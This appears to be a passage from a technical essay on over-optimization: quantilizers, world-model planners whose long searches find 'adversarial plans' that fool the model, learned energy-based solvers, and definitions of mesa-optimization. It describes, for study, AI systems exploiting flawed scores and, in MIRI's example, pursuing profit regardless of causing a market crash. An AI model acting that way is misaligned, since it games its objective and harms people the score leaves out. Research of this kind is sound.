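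Sampling, like the penalty for unusual plans discussed with Turner's graders, protects only against errors below a certain size. Engineers can rely on it only if they know how large the worst errors are, and these errors are so rare that ordinary testing can easily miss them.

### Choosing from the top few percent

The choice from the top 1% doesn't depend on the size of the error. Jessica Taylor developed this idea, which she called quantilization, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the results.

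A quantilizer starts from a base distribution γ over actions, such as the actions a person would be likely to take in the same situation. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q. Compared with γ, it drops the lower-ranked actions and makes each remaining one 1/q times as likely. No action can gain more than that, so for any cost that is never negative,

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under γ

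If q is 0.1, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm as γ on average, and if q is 0.01, at most 100 times as much. The bound holds for every kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to put in the score. Taylor also showed that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected utility.

The guarantee depends on how safe γ is. If people in a certain job cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could cause one in every 10,000 decisions. A quantilizer also misses rare successes. If the candidate with a score of 10 were a brilliant plan instead of a mistake, the quantilizer would still choose it only 1% of the time, because the score would be the same in both cases.

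MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Repetition is a problem because the factors multiply: over three decisions in a row, each from the top 1%, a particular sequence of actions can become 100³, or a million, times as likely as it was under γ. Total expected harm is still at most 100 times what it would be under γ if the harms of separate decisions add up, but it can be up to a million times as high if the harm comes from the combination of actions.

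A maximizer with a small pool has nearly the same protection as a quantilizer. The best of 100 candidates drawn from γ must be one of those 100, so no candidate can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under γ. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has the same bound. The danger in maximizing therefore comes from searching a large pool, or from using a solver such as gradient descent that can leave the base distribution.

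### Planning outside the training data

Robot planning is a good test of this because researchers can carry out a plan in a simulator and compare the result with the prediction. Most of the planners below follow LeCun's basic design, but without guardrail costs. They score a plan by the distance between its predicted final state and the goal. The perception network and the world model are learned, but they stay frozen while the planner runs, so the score is fixed.

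Gradient-based planners adjust a sequence of actions by gradient descent on this score. The cross-entropy method (CEM) samples plans instead of using gradients. In a typical setup, it draws 300 plans from a normal distribution, keeps the best 30, fits a new normal distribution to them and repeats this up to 30 times. It then returns the average of the last 30 plans it kept.

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to a mismatch between how a world model is trained and how it is used. The model learns to predict the next state in recorded trajectories, but the planner applies it to action sequences outside those recordings. Prediction errors grow in unfamiliar states and build up from step to step, and the gradient can lead toward actions that look good only because of these errors. In Push-T, a task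 in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the model's predictions were less accurate on planned trajectories than on recorded ones.

Their two remedies retrain the model. Online World Modeling runs the planner, carries out its plans in the simulator and adds the true results to the training data. Adversarial World Modeling, which doesn't need a simulator, makes small changes to recorded states and actions in the direction that most increases the model's error, and trains the model to still predict the original next state.

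The October 2026 revision of the paper gives results for six simulated tasks, with 50 trials of each. In PointMaze a ball rolls through a maze, in Wall an agent must get through a door, and in Reacher a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. For these tasks and Push-T, the figures are success rates. In Rope and Granular, a robot arm pushes a rope or about 100 small particles into a target shape, and the figures measure how well the result matches that shape on a scale from 0 to 100.

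| Task | Gradient planning, original model | After online training | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |
| Granular | 74.1 | not tested | 78.7 | 80.3 |
| Rope | 17.7 | not tested | 39.5 | 39.5 |

Adversarial training helped on every task, while online training helped only on PointMaze. The result for online training is surprising because the original version of the paper found that both methods closed the gap in prediction error on Push-T. Better predictions along planned trajectories apparently don't guarantee better plans.

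The planner in these tests always took 100 gradient steps. The results are good evidence that adversarial training makes a model more useful at that level of search, but not about much longer searches. The retrained model is more reliable only near recorded behavior. When Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues made much larger changes to the recorded states, performance sometimes dropped sharply, perhaps because the altered states no longer meant the same thing.

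### Longer searches that lose solved problems

A direct test of over-optimization has to vary the length of the search. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) did this in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by carrying out the current plan after every iteration. An adversarial example is an input such as an image optimized until a classifier confidently labels it a cat, though it shows no cat. Similarly, an adversarial plan is one that a world model predicts will come close to the goal but that fails when the agent carries it out. The adversarial rate is the share of problems that the planner solves at some iteration but no longer solves at the last one.

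With CEM, this rate was 52% on Wall, 16% on Cube (a task in which a robot arm moves a cube) and 7% on TwoRoom (another navigation task). The Wall result used the DINO-WM world model, and the other two used LeWM. The predicted cost kept falling as the planner began to fail on these problems, so the failures could not be detected from the score.

Tian and colleagues also tested a third model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which samples many plans and favors those with the best predicted scores. The table gives results for a single search without replanning. The last column shows results with their remedy, the round-trip check.

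| World model | Task | Planner | Adversarial rate | Success alone | Success with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 68% | 24% | 55% |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 52% | 39% | 76% |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 47% | 37% | 41% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 32% | 56% | 94% |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 17% | 62% | 72% |
| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 16% | 64% | 79% |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 14% | 71% | 75% |
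| LeWM | Push-T | CEM | 8% | 82% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 7% | 77% | 81% |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 7% | 86% | 80% |
| JEPA-WM | Push-T | CEM | 6% | 67% | 52% |
| DINO-WM | Push-T | CEM | 0% | 92% | 88% |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 0% | 100% | 92% |

Over-optimization is not inevitable at this scale. With the same type of world model, the same planner lost half of its solved problems on Wall but none on Push-T or PointMaze.

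The problem on Wall came from a mistake in the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but in the stored positions it moved only one. The model learned both rates, so it predicted only half of an action's true effect on the agent's position. CEM then chose actions that were too large. After retraining on corrected positions, the adversarial rate fell from 52% to 5% and success rose from 39% to 82%. Someone who knew to look for this mistake could find and fix it, but the model's error on held-out data had looked normal, so the usual accuracy test did not reveal it.

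### Why a score can rank plans but not improve them

The same model can score some plans well and others so poorly that the scores are useless. In *CriticJEPA*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied a planner that took up to 90 gradient steps to guide a simulated four-legged robot through a maze. Over the first 10 steps, the distance from the goal after carrying out the plan fell from 25.3 to 23.0. By step 90 it had risen slightly to 23.4, although the predicted distance had kept falling. The gap between the predicted and actual distances nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

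They explain this by writing the predicted cost of a plan a as the true cost minus the model's optimism, ε(a). The downhill direction is then

−∇C_pred(a) = −∇C_true(a) + ∇ε(a)

Following the first term improves the plan, while following the second makes the model underestimate the plan's true objective value by a larger amount. The first term can dominate early in the optimization. Once the easy improvements are gone, the solver can still lower the predicted objective value by following the second term.

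Choosing among existing plans is less demanding, because the ranking stays correct if the model overrates every plan by the same amount. Liu and colleagues used the model to rank groups of eight plans and measured how often the truly best plan came first. This happened 12.0% of the time for plans from the long gradient search, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing, and 22% of the time for plans from a network that had learned to propose actions like those in the training data.

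This led them to build a planner that draws a pool of proposals and returns the one the model ranks highest. It solved 78.7% of tasks, compared with 67.6% for gradient search and 44.7% for carrying out a single unranked proposal. Adding five short gradient steps, with a penalty for moving away from the proposal, raised success to 89.1%. On one model, the success rate was 94.7% with two such steps but 90.7% with twenty.

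The version without gradient steps is close to a quantilizer, with the proposal network as γ. It chooses from pools of 100, 100 and 200 candidates at three levels, and each choice sets the target for the level below. In the worst case, this can make a combination of choices two million times as likely as under the proposal network alone, and repeated replanning can increase that factor further. The formal guarantee is therefore weak, even though the planner works well in practice.

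In *When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026), a planner solved 9 of 16 problems after 4 updates, 8 of the same problems after 8 updates, and 7 after 12 updates. All the changes came from one group of related scenes, so this is weak evidence that more updates hurt. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) looked for extra exploitation by a planner that combines gradients with sampling and found none. All the planners it tested overestimated their returns by similar amounts, from about 2.1 at the shortest planning horizon to about 2.5 at the longest. Exploitation can also occur without gradients, as it did with CEM on Wall.

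### Failures that come from too little search

Many failures instead come from a search that optimizes the score poorly. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*, Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) changed the search but kept the same world models, score and number of plans tried. The models read actions in blocks of five, but standard CEM draws all five independently, so they partly cancel each other out. Yin and colleagues drew one action per block and repeated it five times. Over 1,188 trials with three world models, failures fell from 135 to 61, so at least 55% of the original failures came from the search.

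This category includes both missing a good plan and choosing an overrated one. But on 24 Push-T tasks examined more closely, standard CEM already stayed within the range of the training data, so the improvement there did not come from pulling plans back into that range. More effective search through a learned model can improve results.

The same change had mixed effects on a planner that returns its single best-scoring plan instead of an average. Out of 96 trials of each task, its successes rose from 35 to 54 on Wall and from 75 to 90 on PointMaze, but fell from 52 to 34 on Push-T. In the 24 Push-T tasks, it solved 6 and CEM solved 21. It left the training range in 35.4% of its five-step movements with repeated actions, compared with 0.7% for CEM. Its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.132, but the states it reached had a median cost of 0.535. For CEM, the two figures were 0.075 and 0.081.

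Averaging helps because the extremes of individual plans tend to cancel out, but it can't remove an error that all the best plans share. On Wall, the model underestimated every movement, which would favor oversized actions across the plans that CEM averages.

### How far the remedies go

An obvious remedy is to clip actions to the range in the training data. With CEM, this lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% on Wall and from 7% to 1% on TwoRoom, but left it at 16% on Cube. Tian and colleagues point out that clipping doesn't prevent adversarial plans whose actions stay within that range. Clipping can also rule out good plans. On TwoRoom, success fell from 77% to 70% even though clipping almost eliminated adversarial plans.

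Their round-trip check looks for disagreement between a plan and its own predicted future. A small network reads two consecutive predicted states and estimates the total of the five actions between them. It estimates only the total because the two states don't reveal the order in which the actions happened. If the plan's actions add up to four units of movement but the predicted states look like two, the check adds a penalty:

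adjusted cost = predicted cost + λ × average squared mismatch

Suppose an adversarial plan has a predicted cost of 1 and a mismatch of 5, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 3 and a mismatch of 1. The working plan scores better if λ, the weight on the mismatch, is more than 0.5. An adversarial plan with no mismatch gets no penalty, however wrong its prediction is.

The check nearly doubled CEM's success on Wall and added at most 3.1% to planning time. Two alternatives did worse there: stopping the search early gave 56% success, and penalizing disagreement among five models gave 61%. The check helped most where planners lost many solved problems and brought no significant gain where they lost few.

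Doubling the number of iterations, a harder test, lowered CEM's success on Wall from 39% to 28% without the check and from 76% to 65% with it. On Cube, success with the check rose slightly, from 79% to 82%. The decline on Wall suggests that a longer search can find plans that satisfy the check and still fail. This isn't surprising, because the check is another learned function, and adding it to the cost makes it part of what the solver optimizes. The check moves the point at which over-optimization begins, sometimes by a lot.

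A gradient planner from February 2026 prevents one way a solver can improve its score without improving the plan. It treats the intermediate states as search variables along with the actions, and penalizes states that don't follow from one another according to the world model. This lets it optimize all the steps at once. But a solver that can change states freely might make a physically meaningless change to one that still improves the model's next prediction. The planner therefore passes gradients through the model's action input but not its state input. On Push-T plans of 40 steps, this raised the success rate from 46.6% to 59.0%.

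Those figures measure success under the learned world model, so they are weak evidence that the plans would work outside it. Blocking state gradients makes the solver more stable, but it doesn't make the score more accurate or address the misleading actions that were the problem on Wall.

Replanning from a new observation may be the most effective remedy for small mistakes. It works because the observation corrects any errors in the predicted state. When the agent on Wall stopped each search after 10 iterations and made a second plan from wherever the first had left it, CEM succeeded 88% of the time, almost the same as the 89% with the check. On Cube, replanning still left a gap, with 70% success for CEM alone and 81% with the check. Replanning can't help if the first plan does something irreversible.

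### When the score is exact

Everything so far depends on the score being wrong about some candidates. Some checks have no false positives. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, and a Sudoku checker accepts a completed grid only if it breaks no rule. With a check like this, the error rate in the opening example falls from one in 10,000 to zero, and the best of a billion candidates is as trustworthy as the best of ten. Turner's argument about mistaken graders doesn't apply, and more search only makes the system more likely to find a valid answer.

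A search optimizes the score as implemented, including any bugs. If a bug makes a proof checker accept one kind of invalid proof, a strong enough search may find such a proof, just as it may find any other rare error in a score. Such a bug is easier to rule out than an error in a trained network, because a checker can be short enough for people to read and a second program can check the same proof. Engineers have no comparable way to check a world model's predictions for every possible plan.

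A score can be computed exactly and still fail to measure what its designer intended. Suppose someone wants a proof that a scheduling program never double-books a room, but accidentally defines a valid booking so that no booking qualifies. The formal statement is then true of every program, and the checker will correctly accept a very short proof of it. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended requirement to find the mistake, because searching harder or rechecking the proof won't reveal it.

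The score can also omit side effects. MIRI gives the example of an AI that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. This problem arises even if the AI's profit is measured to the cent. A wider search increases the risk if some of the most profitable strategies destabilize the market.

Improving the world model doesn't help here, because the AI could predict the crash perfectly and still go ahead. Engineers could add a penalty for crashes if they anticipated them and could define them. A quantilizer doesn't need that foresight, because its bound also covers harms that are missing from the score. If it imitates human traders and picks at random from the top 1% of their strategies, its expected damage from crashes is at most 100 times theirs. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often those traders cause crashes and how often the AI chooses a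 strategy.

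## Does the running system optimize the objective it is said to optimize?

The world-model planners in those tests did lower their scores, but failed because the scores were wrong. A system can also fail by returning answers that its stated objective doesn't explain, even if its code looks like a solver. This can happen more easily when training has shaped more of the system.

### Learned updates on a known score

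In variational inference, the solver adjusts a distribution q to raise the evidence bound. *Iterative Amortized Inference* (2018) replaces the usual gradient step with a trained network. At each step the network receives the current parameters of q, written λ, and the gradient of the bound L, and it returns new parameters:

λ ← f(∇L, λ)

Ordinary gradient ascent is the special case in which f adds a fixed multiple of the gradient to λ. *Predictive Coding, Variational Autoencoders, and Biological Connections* (2020) describes one version as learned negative feedback, because the network turns prediction errors into corrections. Semi-amortized methods that learn only the starting guess still update it with ordinary gradient steps.

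For the thermometer with a reading of 2, and with v held at ½, the bound is −2.27 − (m − 1)², so its slope in m is 2 − 2m. A learned rule that adds half the slope to m reaches the correct answer, 1, in one step from any starting point. The rule also works for the less accurate thermometer, whose noise variance is 3, because the slope changes when the energy does. Starting from 0, it moves to 0.33, 0.44 and 0.48, approaching the correct answer, 0.5. The halving network does not use the slope, so it still outputs 1 for this thermometer.

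A trained rule need not follow the slope this closely. For example, training could produce a rule that adds 0.4 times the slope plus a constant 0.1. This rule settles at 1.125, and if it starts at the right answer, it moves away and lowers the bound.

A program can catch this, because it can still evaluate the bound. It can compute the bound before and after each step and reject any step that lowers it. The final answer then never scores worse than the starting guess, whatever the network has learned. Nor can a bad update rule push the true bound above log p(x). (Large models have to estimate the bound from samples, which adds some noise.)

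A low bound is harder to interpret, because the network may have stopped too early or the reading may have been improbable. Running plain gradient ascent from the point where the network stopped helps distinguish these cases. If the bound rises a lot, the network stopped too early.

### Learned proposals with an exact correction

In MCMC, training can shape the moves without affecting the long-run result. The simple Metropolis rule assumes that the algorithm is as likely to propose a move as its reverse. The Metropolis–Hastings rule drops this assumption and accepts a move with probability

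e^(−Δ) × (chance of proposing the reverse move) / (chance of proposing the move)

or with certainty if this number is above 1. As *A Langevin sampling algorithm inspired by the Adam optimizer* (2025) notes, the framework allows many kinds of proposal. In 2018 Daniel Levy and colleagues trained a neural network to make the proposals. If such a network stays frozen during the run, and its proposals can eventually lead anywhere, the chain visits candidates in the right proportions in the long run, however badly the network was trained.

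The sampler may need a very long run to match its target distribution. Suppose the target has two equally probable clusters of candidates, or modes, and the learned proposals give a 0.001 chance of crossing between them at each step. The chance of crossing at least once in 100 steps is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. If every run starts in the left mode, about 9% of runs are in the right mode after 100 steps, instead of the target's 50%. After 1,000 steps, 43% are in the right mode. A network whose proposals crossed 100 times as often would bring that share to about 50% well within 100 steps.

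Every acceptance decision during the short run is correct, so auditing them one by one would reveal no errors. But if the modes were two kinds of plan that the objective scored equally, the starting point and the learned proposals would determine which kind the system found.

Many systems leave out the acceptance test to save computation, and this changes the target itself. Langevin dynamics, the usual sampler for learned energies, takes a gradient step and adds random noise:

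z ← z − s × (slope of E at z) + √(2s) × (standard normal noise)

On the thermometer energy with a step size s of 0.25, this sampler settles into a distribution with the right mean, 1, but a variance of ⅔ instead of ½. Running it longer doesn't correct the variance. A step size of 0.01 reduces the variance to 0.505, but the chain needs far more steps. Adding the Metropolis–Hastings test would remove the error in the long run. *Minimal-Dissipation Learning for Energy-Based Models* (2025) points out that even then, samples from any finite run don't exactly match the model's distribution.

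### Energies trained through their own descent

When the energy is also learned, training can fit it to the solver. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) describes networks trained to take a context and a candidate prediction and return a single energy value. To predict the next word, the system starts with a random guess at every word's probability and improves it by gradient descent on the energy. Training compares the final prediction with the actual word, then traces the error back through all the descent steps to the network's weights.

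The code does take gradient steps on the energy, but the training error depends on where the descent ends, not on how low the energy is there. Suppose the energy is (y − c)²/2, the right answer is 1, and the solver takes one step of size 0.25 from a starting guess of 0. The step ends at c/4, so training sets c to 4 and the system answers correctly. But the energy is lowest at y = 4, so each further step would lower the energy and move the answer farther from 1, to 1.75 after the second step and 2.31 after the third.

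Varying the number of steps during training discourages this solution, because c = 4 gives the right answer only after exactly one step. If the descents are long enough to settle, c has to be 1. Gladstone and colleagues varied the number of steps and the step size, added noise to the descent, and used a replay buffer, which starts some descents where earlier ones ended.

They tested how much each technique contributed on text made of nested brackets, which was unlike the training data. The table gives the percentage improvement in perplexity when the system did extra computation. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among.

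| Training | More steps | More steps, then the lowest-energy candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All four techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Fixed step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |
| Fixed number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| No noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| No replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |

With a fixed step size, extra steps made the predictions slightly worse, as in the one-step example. With all four techniques, extra steps helped, and choosing the lowest-energy candidate from several descents helped more. This is decent evidence that lower energy goes with higher quality among the candidates the descents produce, but weaker evidence about the global minimum, which the system may never reach.

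Gladstone and colleagues report that their energy-based models improved up to 35% faster than a standard transformer recipe as training scale grew, and that extra computation on each word improved language results by up to 29%. In one comparison, the energy-based model was worse than the transformer on text like its training data, with a perplexity of 33.4 against the transformer's 31.4, but better on three of four other datasets. On images with more noise than in training, it removed noise better than a diffusion transformer while using 1% as many forward passes.

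The largest model had 800 million parameters, which is small for a language model. Training and use both take more compute than for an ordinary transformer, and a badly chosen step size can make training unstable. The models also perform poorly when many different answers are valid, probably because the training method favors an energy function with a single minimum.

### Short runs that leave their energy behind

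Research on image generation had already produced real versions of the one-step example. The classic way to train an energy function on images is to lower the energy of real images and raise the energy of images sampled from the current model. In theory, each sample comes from a Markov chain that has run long enough to reach the model's distribution. In *Learning Non-Convergent Non-Persistent Short-Run MCMC Toward Energy-Based Model*, Nijkamp, Zhu and colleagues (2019) instead ran a fixed number of Langevin steps, between 5 and 100, from random noise each time, and trained the energy function as if the results were proper samples. The method produced what they called "a wrong sampler of a wrong model", but the images looked realistic.

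The method works because training stops changing the energy once the short-run samples match the real images in certain features. For the simple energy (y − c)²/2, that feature is the average. If the data average 1 and the sampler takes one step of size 0.25 from 0, the sample lands at c/4, ignoring noise, so this method also arrives at c = 4. The energy is then useful only for guiding that number of steps. After training, Nijkamp and colleagues discard it as a model of the data and keep the short run as an image generator.

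Nijkamp, Hill and colleagues (2019) let the chains run much longer in a companion paper, *On the Anatomy of MCMC-Based Maximum Likelihood Learning of Energy-Based Models*. In all the earlier models of this type that they examined, long runs produced oversaturated, unrealistic images with much lower energy than real ones. Interpreted as a probability model, such an energy function makes these images far more likely than photographs, even though the system normally generates images close to photographs.

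They also found that this happens because, when the sampler adds little noise, training adjusts the steepness of the energy until the whole run covers about the average distance from a noise image to a real one. Doubling the number of steps in each run roughly halves the length of each step, so the runs still end partway to the minimum.

Nijkamp and colleagues fixed this defect by matching the noise to the scale of variation in the data, running 500 steps per training update, and letting each chain continue from one update to the next. Long runs then produced realistic images too. Starting every chain from noise would have taken about 20,000 steps per update, which explains why researchers prefer short runs.

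Later work tied the problem to mixing time, the number of steps a chain needs to produce a sample independent of where it started. In *Equilibrium and non-Equilibrium regimes in the learning of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, Decelle, Furtlehner and Seoane (2021) studied simple two-layer energy models on nine datasets. Mixing time grew during training, so a number of steps that was enough at first could later be too few. One model, trained with ten steps from random starts, drew good handwritten digits after ten steps but too many 1s in longer runs. Another, trained with chains that began at real images, reached a high likelihood but couldn't draw any digits from a random start. Decelle and colleagues think the problem probably affects energy models trained by maximum likelihood in general.

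*Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. With too little sampling, the model comes close to the best fit, then gets worse and settles at a poorer fit. Stopping training early helps in this case, but not when there is enough sampling.

The problem is milder in the 609-million-parameter energy-based image model that Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026) trained with 40 sampling steps in *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis*. They measured quality by FID, which compares a set of generated images with real ones (lower is better). The best FID, 3.82, came at 60 steps. With more steps, individual images kept getting sharper and more typical of their class, but the set lost variety and FID rose. The example images at 120 steps still show a recognizable snail and lemon, unlike the garish long-run images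 of 2019.

The loss of variety may come from the sampler rather than the energy. Lee and colleagues tune the step size and the noise separately, which they acknowledge makes the sampler biased. Too little noise for a given step size would concentrate the samples at low energies even if the energy were perfect. Either way, a developer who describes this system by its energy alone omits the step count, which also affects the output.

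### A language model built from energy steps

An Energy-Based Transformer uses a whole network to calculate an energy, then descends it. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, instead designed a language model whose layers are themselves steps on an energy. (*Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) shows that existing transformer layers can also be read this way if they share weights.) NRGPT applies one block repeatedly, and each token has its own energy, which depends on that token and the ones before it. The update is

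x ← x − η × (slope of E with respect to g)

where x is the token's internal state, g is a normalized version of x, and η is a matrix that training may adjust.

The matrix η determines whether a step lowers the energy. Without normalization, the step follows the direction of steepest descent if η is the identity. If η rotates the energy gradient by 90 degrees, a small step moves along a line of equal energy, and if η reverses the gradient, the step raises the energy. The condition for descent is therefore that η never turns a vector by more than 90 degrees. Normalization makes this condition much stricter. Dehmamy and colleagues found a practical way to meet it by making η a positive multiple of the scale factors that the normalization already uses.

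Even that doesn't guarantee that a token's energy falls from the start, because the earlier tokens are also moving, and their movement can raise the energy of later ones. The tokens settle in order, and a token's energy is sure to fall only after all the tokens before it have settled. The derivation assumes very small steps, so a large step could still overshoot. In a test with η set to the identity and 30 steps per input, the energies of individual tokens rose and fell at first, but every run ended with a lower energy than it started with.

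Dehmamy and colleagues note that changes in energy would be an unreliable signal for when to stop, because the tokens move in parallel. *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) describes a stronger guarantee for the earlier Energy Transformer, whose tokens all share one energy that falls at every update. Its output is the point where the updates stop. But that design fills gaps in a complete pattern, and the guarantee fails if each token can attend only to earlier ones, as in ordinary language models.

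The energy also reduces performance somewhat. The table compares NRGPT's validation loss on web text (lower is better) with those of a standard GPT and a recurrent GPT, which repeats one ordinary block.

| Model | Same width | Similar number of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 2.92 (124M) | 2.93 (124M) |
| Recurrent GPT | 3.45 (85M) | 3.08 (126M) |
| NRGPT | 3.47 (90M) | 3.30 (128M) |

At the same width, the recurrent GPT does about as badly as NRGPT, so almost all of the gap between NRGPT and GPT comes from repeating one block. At similar sizes, repetition accounts for 0.15 of the gap and the energy-based design for another 0.22. NRGPT also needs up to twice the computation per step of a recurrent GPT of the same size. However, Dehmamy and colleagues report that NRGPT has an advantage on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

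These losses compare different architectures, not the same model with and without guaranteed descent, so they don't show how much guaranteed descent alone reduces performance. Dehmamy and colleagues say only that the conditions for descent don't necessarily produce the best-performing models. If η is unconstrained, training can find updates that work better but don't lower the objective.

That freedom affects one of their safety suggestions, adding terms to the energy that steer the model away from undesirable outputs. They expect this to make the model resist malicious prompts better than current language models do. But η also transforms the slope of any added term. If η turns that slope by 90 degrees, the model moves along the edge of the forbidden region instead of away from it, and if η turns it further, the penalty pushes the model into the region. An engineer who adds a penalty therefore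 has to check η as well as the energy.

### Iteration without a stated objective

Deep equilibrium networks and recurrent-depth networks iterate without an energy function. In a deep equilibrium network, the output is a state z that satisfies f(z, x) = z, where f is a trained function and x is the input. Any method of solving the equation will work. A recurrent-depth network, such as a looped transformer, may stop before the state settles.

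Convergence is a weak guarantee in such networks. Suppose f rotates each point in the plane 90 degrees counterclockwise about the origin and halves its distance from the origin. Applying f repeatedly moves (1, 0) to (0, ½), then (−¼, 0), then (0, −⅛), spiraling inward. All starting points converge to the same fixed point, the origin.

Its update is not the downhill slope of any energy. At every point except the origin, the update f(z) − z combines a pull toward the origin with a counterclockwise push. If it were a downhill slope, a walker going counterclockwise around a circle would go downhill all the way and return to the starting point lower than before, which is impossible. The algebra gives the same result. The update is

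(−z₁ − z₂/2, z₁/2 − z₂)

and for a slope, the derivative of the first part with respect to z₂ would have to equal the derivative of the second with respect to z₁. Here they are −½ and ½.

The distance to the origin still halves at every step. In NRGPT's terms, each update is a gradient step on half the squared distance, with an η that rotates the gradient by about 27 degrees. As with looped transformers, minimizing a function in this sense doesn't make the answer right. If the whole system is shifted so that its fixed point is some other point a, the updates approach a just as reliably, and training could have put a at the correct answer or at a wrong one.

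HRM, a small looped network for solving puzzles, can settle on wrong answers as well as right ones, according to earlier work cited in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026). The system in that paper learns an energy over its internal states and updates them by noisy gradient descent on that energy. Its training includes a term that encourages the state to settle when the answer is right and to keep moving when it is wrong.

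On a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles, this system solved 99.4% with one attempt and 99.9% when it returned the lowest-energy result of five attempts. Accuracy kept rising when the system ran for more than the four iterations used in training. In a version without multiple training candidates, replacing the energy step with a directly learned update lowered single-attempt accuracy from 98.96% to 60.05%. This is weaker evidence for explicit descent than the size of the drop suggests, because the comparison kept a training setup designed for the energy version. Other looped networks with directly learned updates reach 93% to 98% on the same puzzles, though they have more parameters.

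The extra training term also contributes to accuracy, which fell to 45.32% without it, even with the energy in place. Chen and colleagues also found that the state can settle at spurious minima, where the energy is locally lowest but the answer is wrong. Their energy is a learned estimate of which states lead to good answers, and it doesn't contain the rules of Sudoku.

### Checks on a running system

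Dai and Du describe an energy model as three choices: the energy, the procedure that searches or samples it, and the method that trains it. They suggest creating new algorithms by replacing one and keeping the other two. Replacing only the search or sampling procedure can also test whether the stated objective explains a system's answers. If it does, the answers should stay the same.

The table applies four such checks to the small examples. The thermometer solver and the rotating function each take 20 steps. The third system, the energy that training fitted to a single step, has its minimum at 4.

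| Check | Thermometer | Energy fitted to one step | Rotating function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute the score at the start and end | Falls from 2 to 1 | Falls from 8 to 4.5 | No score to compute |
| Double the steps | Answer stays at 1 | Answer moves from 1 to 1.75 | Stays at the origin |
| Start from 2 | Still 1 | Now 2.5 | Still the origin |
| Use an exact solver | Still 1 | Now 4 | Still the origin |

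Recomputing the score can show that a learned update made things worse. This check is most useful when people know what the score means, as with the evidence bound. The energy fitted to one step passes the check because that step lowers the energy.

Running that system for more steps immediately reveals the problem, as it did with the image models of 2019. If the answer gets worse while the energy falls, the energy function is probably wrong. If the energy rises instead, the solver isn't minimizing it, though a sampler's energy can also rise by chance.

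Different starting points can reveal modes that a short run misses. If the chance of crossing between two modes is 0.001 per step, and ten runs of 100 steps all start in the left mode, there is a 37% chance that none of them leaves it. If some of the runs started in each mode, the results would almost always show both. The location of the other mode may be unknown, so the starting points need to be widely spread.

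Replacing the solver is the most demanding check because it removes whatever the energy and its original solver had learned to do together. *Combining complex Langevin dynamics with score-based and energy-based diffusion models* (2025) applied this check to a physics problem. The researchers trained ten energies as part of a diffusion model, then sampled from them again with Metropolis–Hastings, using nothing else from the original system. The results agreed well with those of the other methods, which is good evidence that the energies described the distribution.

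The rotating function passes every check that applies to it, but it would also pass if its fixed point were a wrong answer. Chen and colleagues' system fails on roughly 400 of about 423,000 test puzzles, even when it uses the lowest-energy result of five. A Sudoku checker would find those mistakes regardless of the energy.

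## Do networks learn optimization of their own, and toward what?

Developers can recompute a score or replace a solver only if it is written in the code. When training has produced optimization inside a network, researchers have to infer the solver and its objective from weights, activations and behavior. The evidence they should look for depends on how they define optimization.

### What would count

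Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 definition counts a network as an optimizer only if it runs an internal search guided by an objective it represents. Abram Demski replies in *Selection vs Control* that this leaves out much of what people call optimization. A selection process tries out candidates, scores them and returns a good one, while a controller gets a single attempt and corrects its course along the way, like a heat-seeking missile. Thermostats are controllers, and so are plants, which achieve complicated things without seeming to represent a target internally. A missile may have a simple model of where its target is heading and still steer by formula instead of searching, so the definition excludes it. A chess program is a controller that uses selection, since it has one attempt at the game but searches before each move.

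Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its behavior rather than its internal structure. Such a system moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, and still gets there if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's example is a program that finds the square root of 2 by gradient descent. If someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running, it will still return the same answer, given enough time. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result if their data were changed mid-run. By this definition, a ball rolling into a valley is an optimizing system, but a feed-forward network that recognizes faces is not.

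Each definition requires different evidence. To show selection, researchers have to look inside the network and find candidates, scores, and a step that uses the scores to choose among the candidates. To show control, they need to observe the network's behavior across many situations and compare it with a baseline for what an unoptimized system would have done. Demski thinks any such baseline is partly subjective. To apply Flint's definition, they have to disturb the system in the middle of a run.

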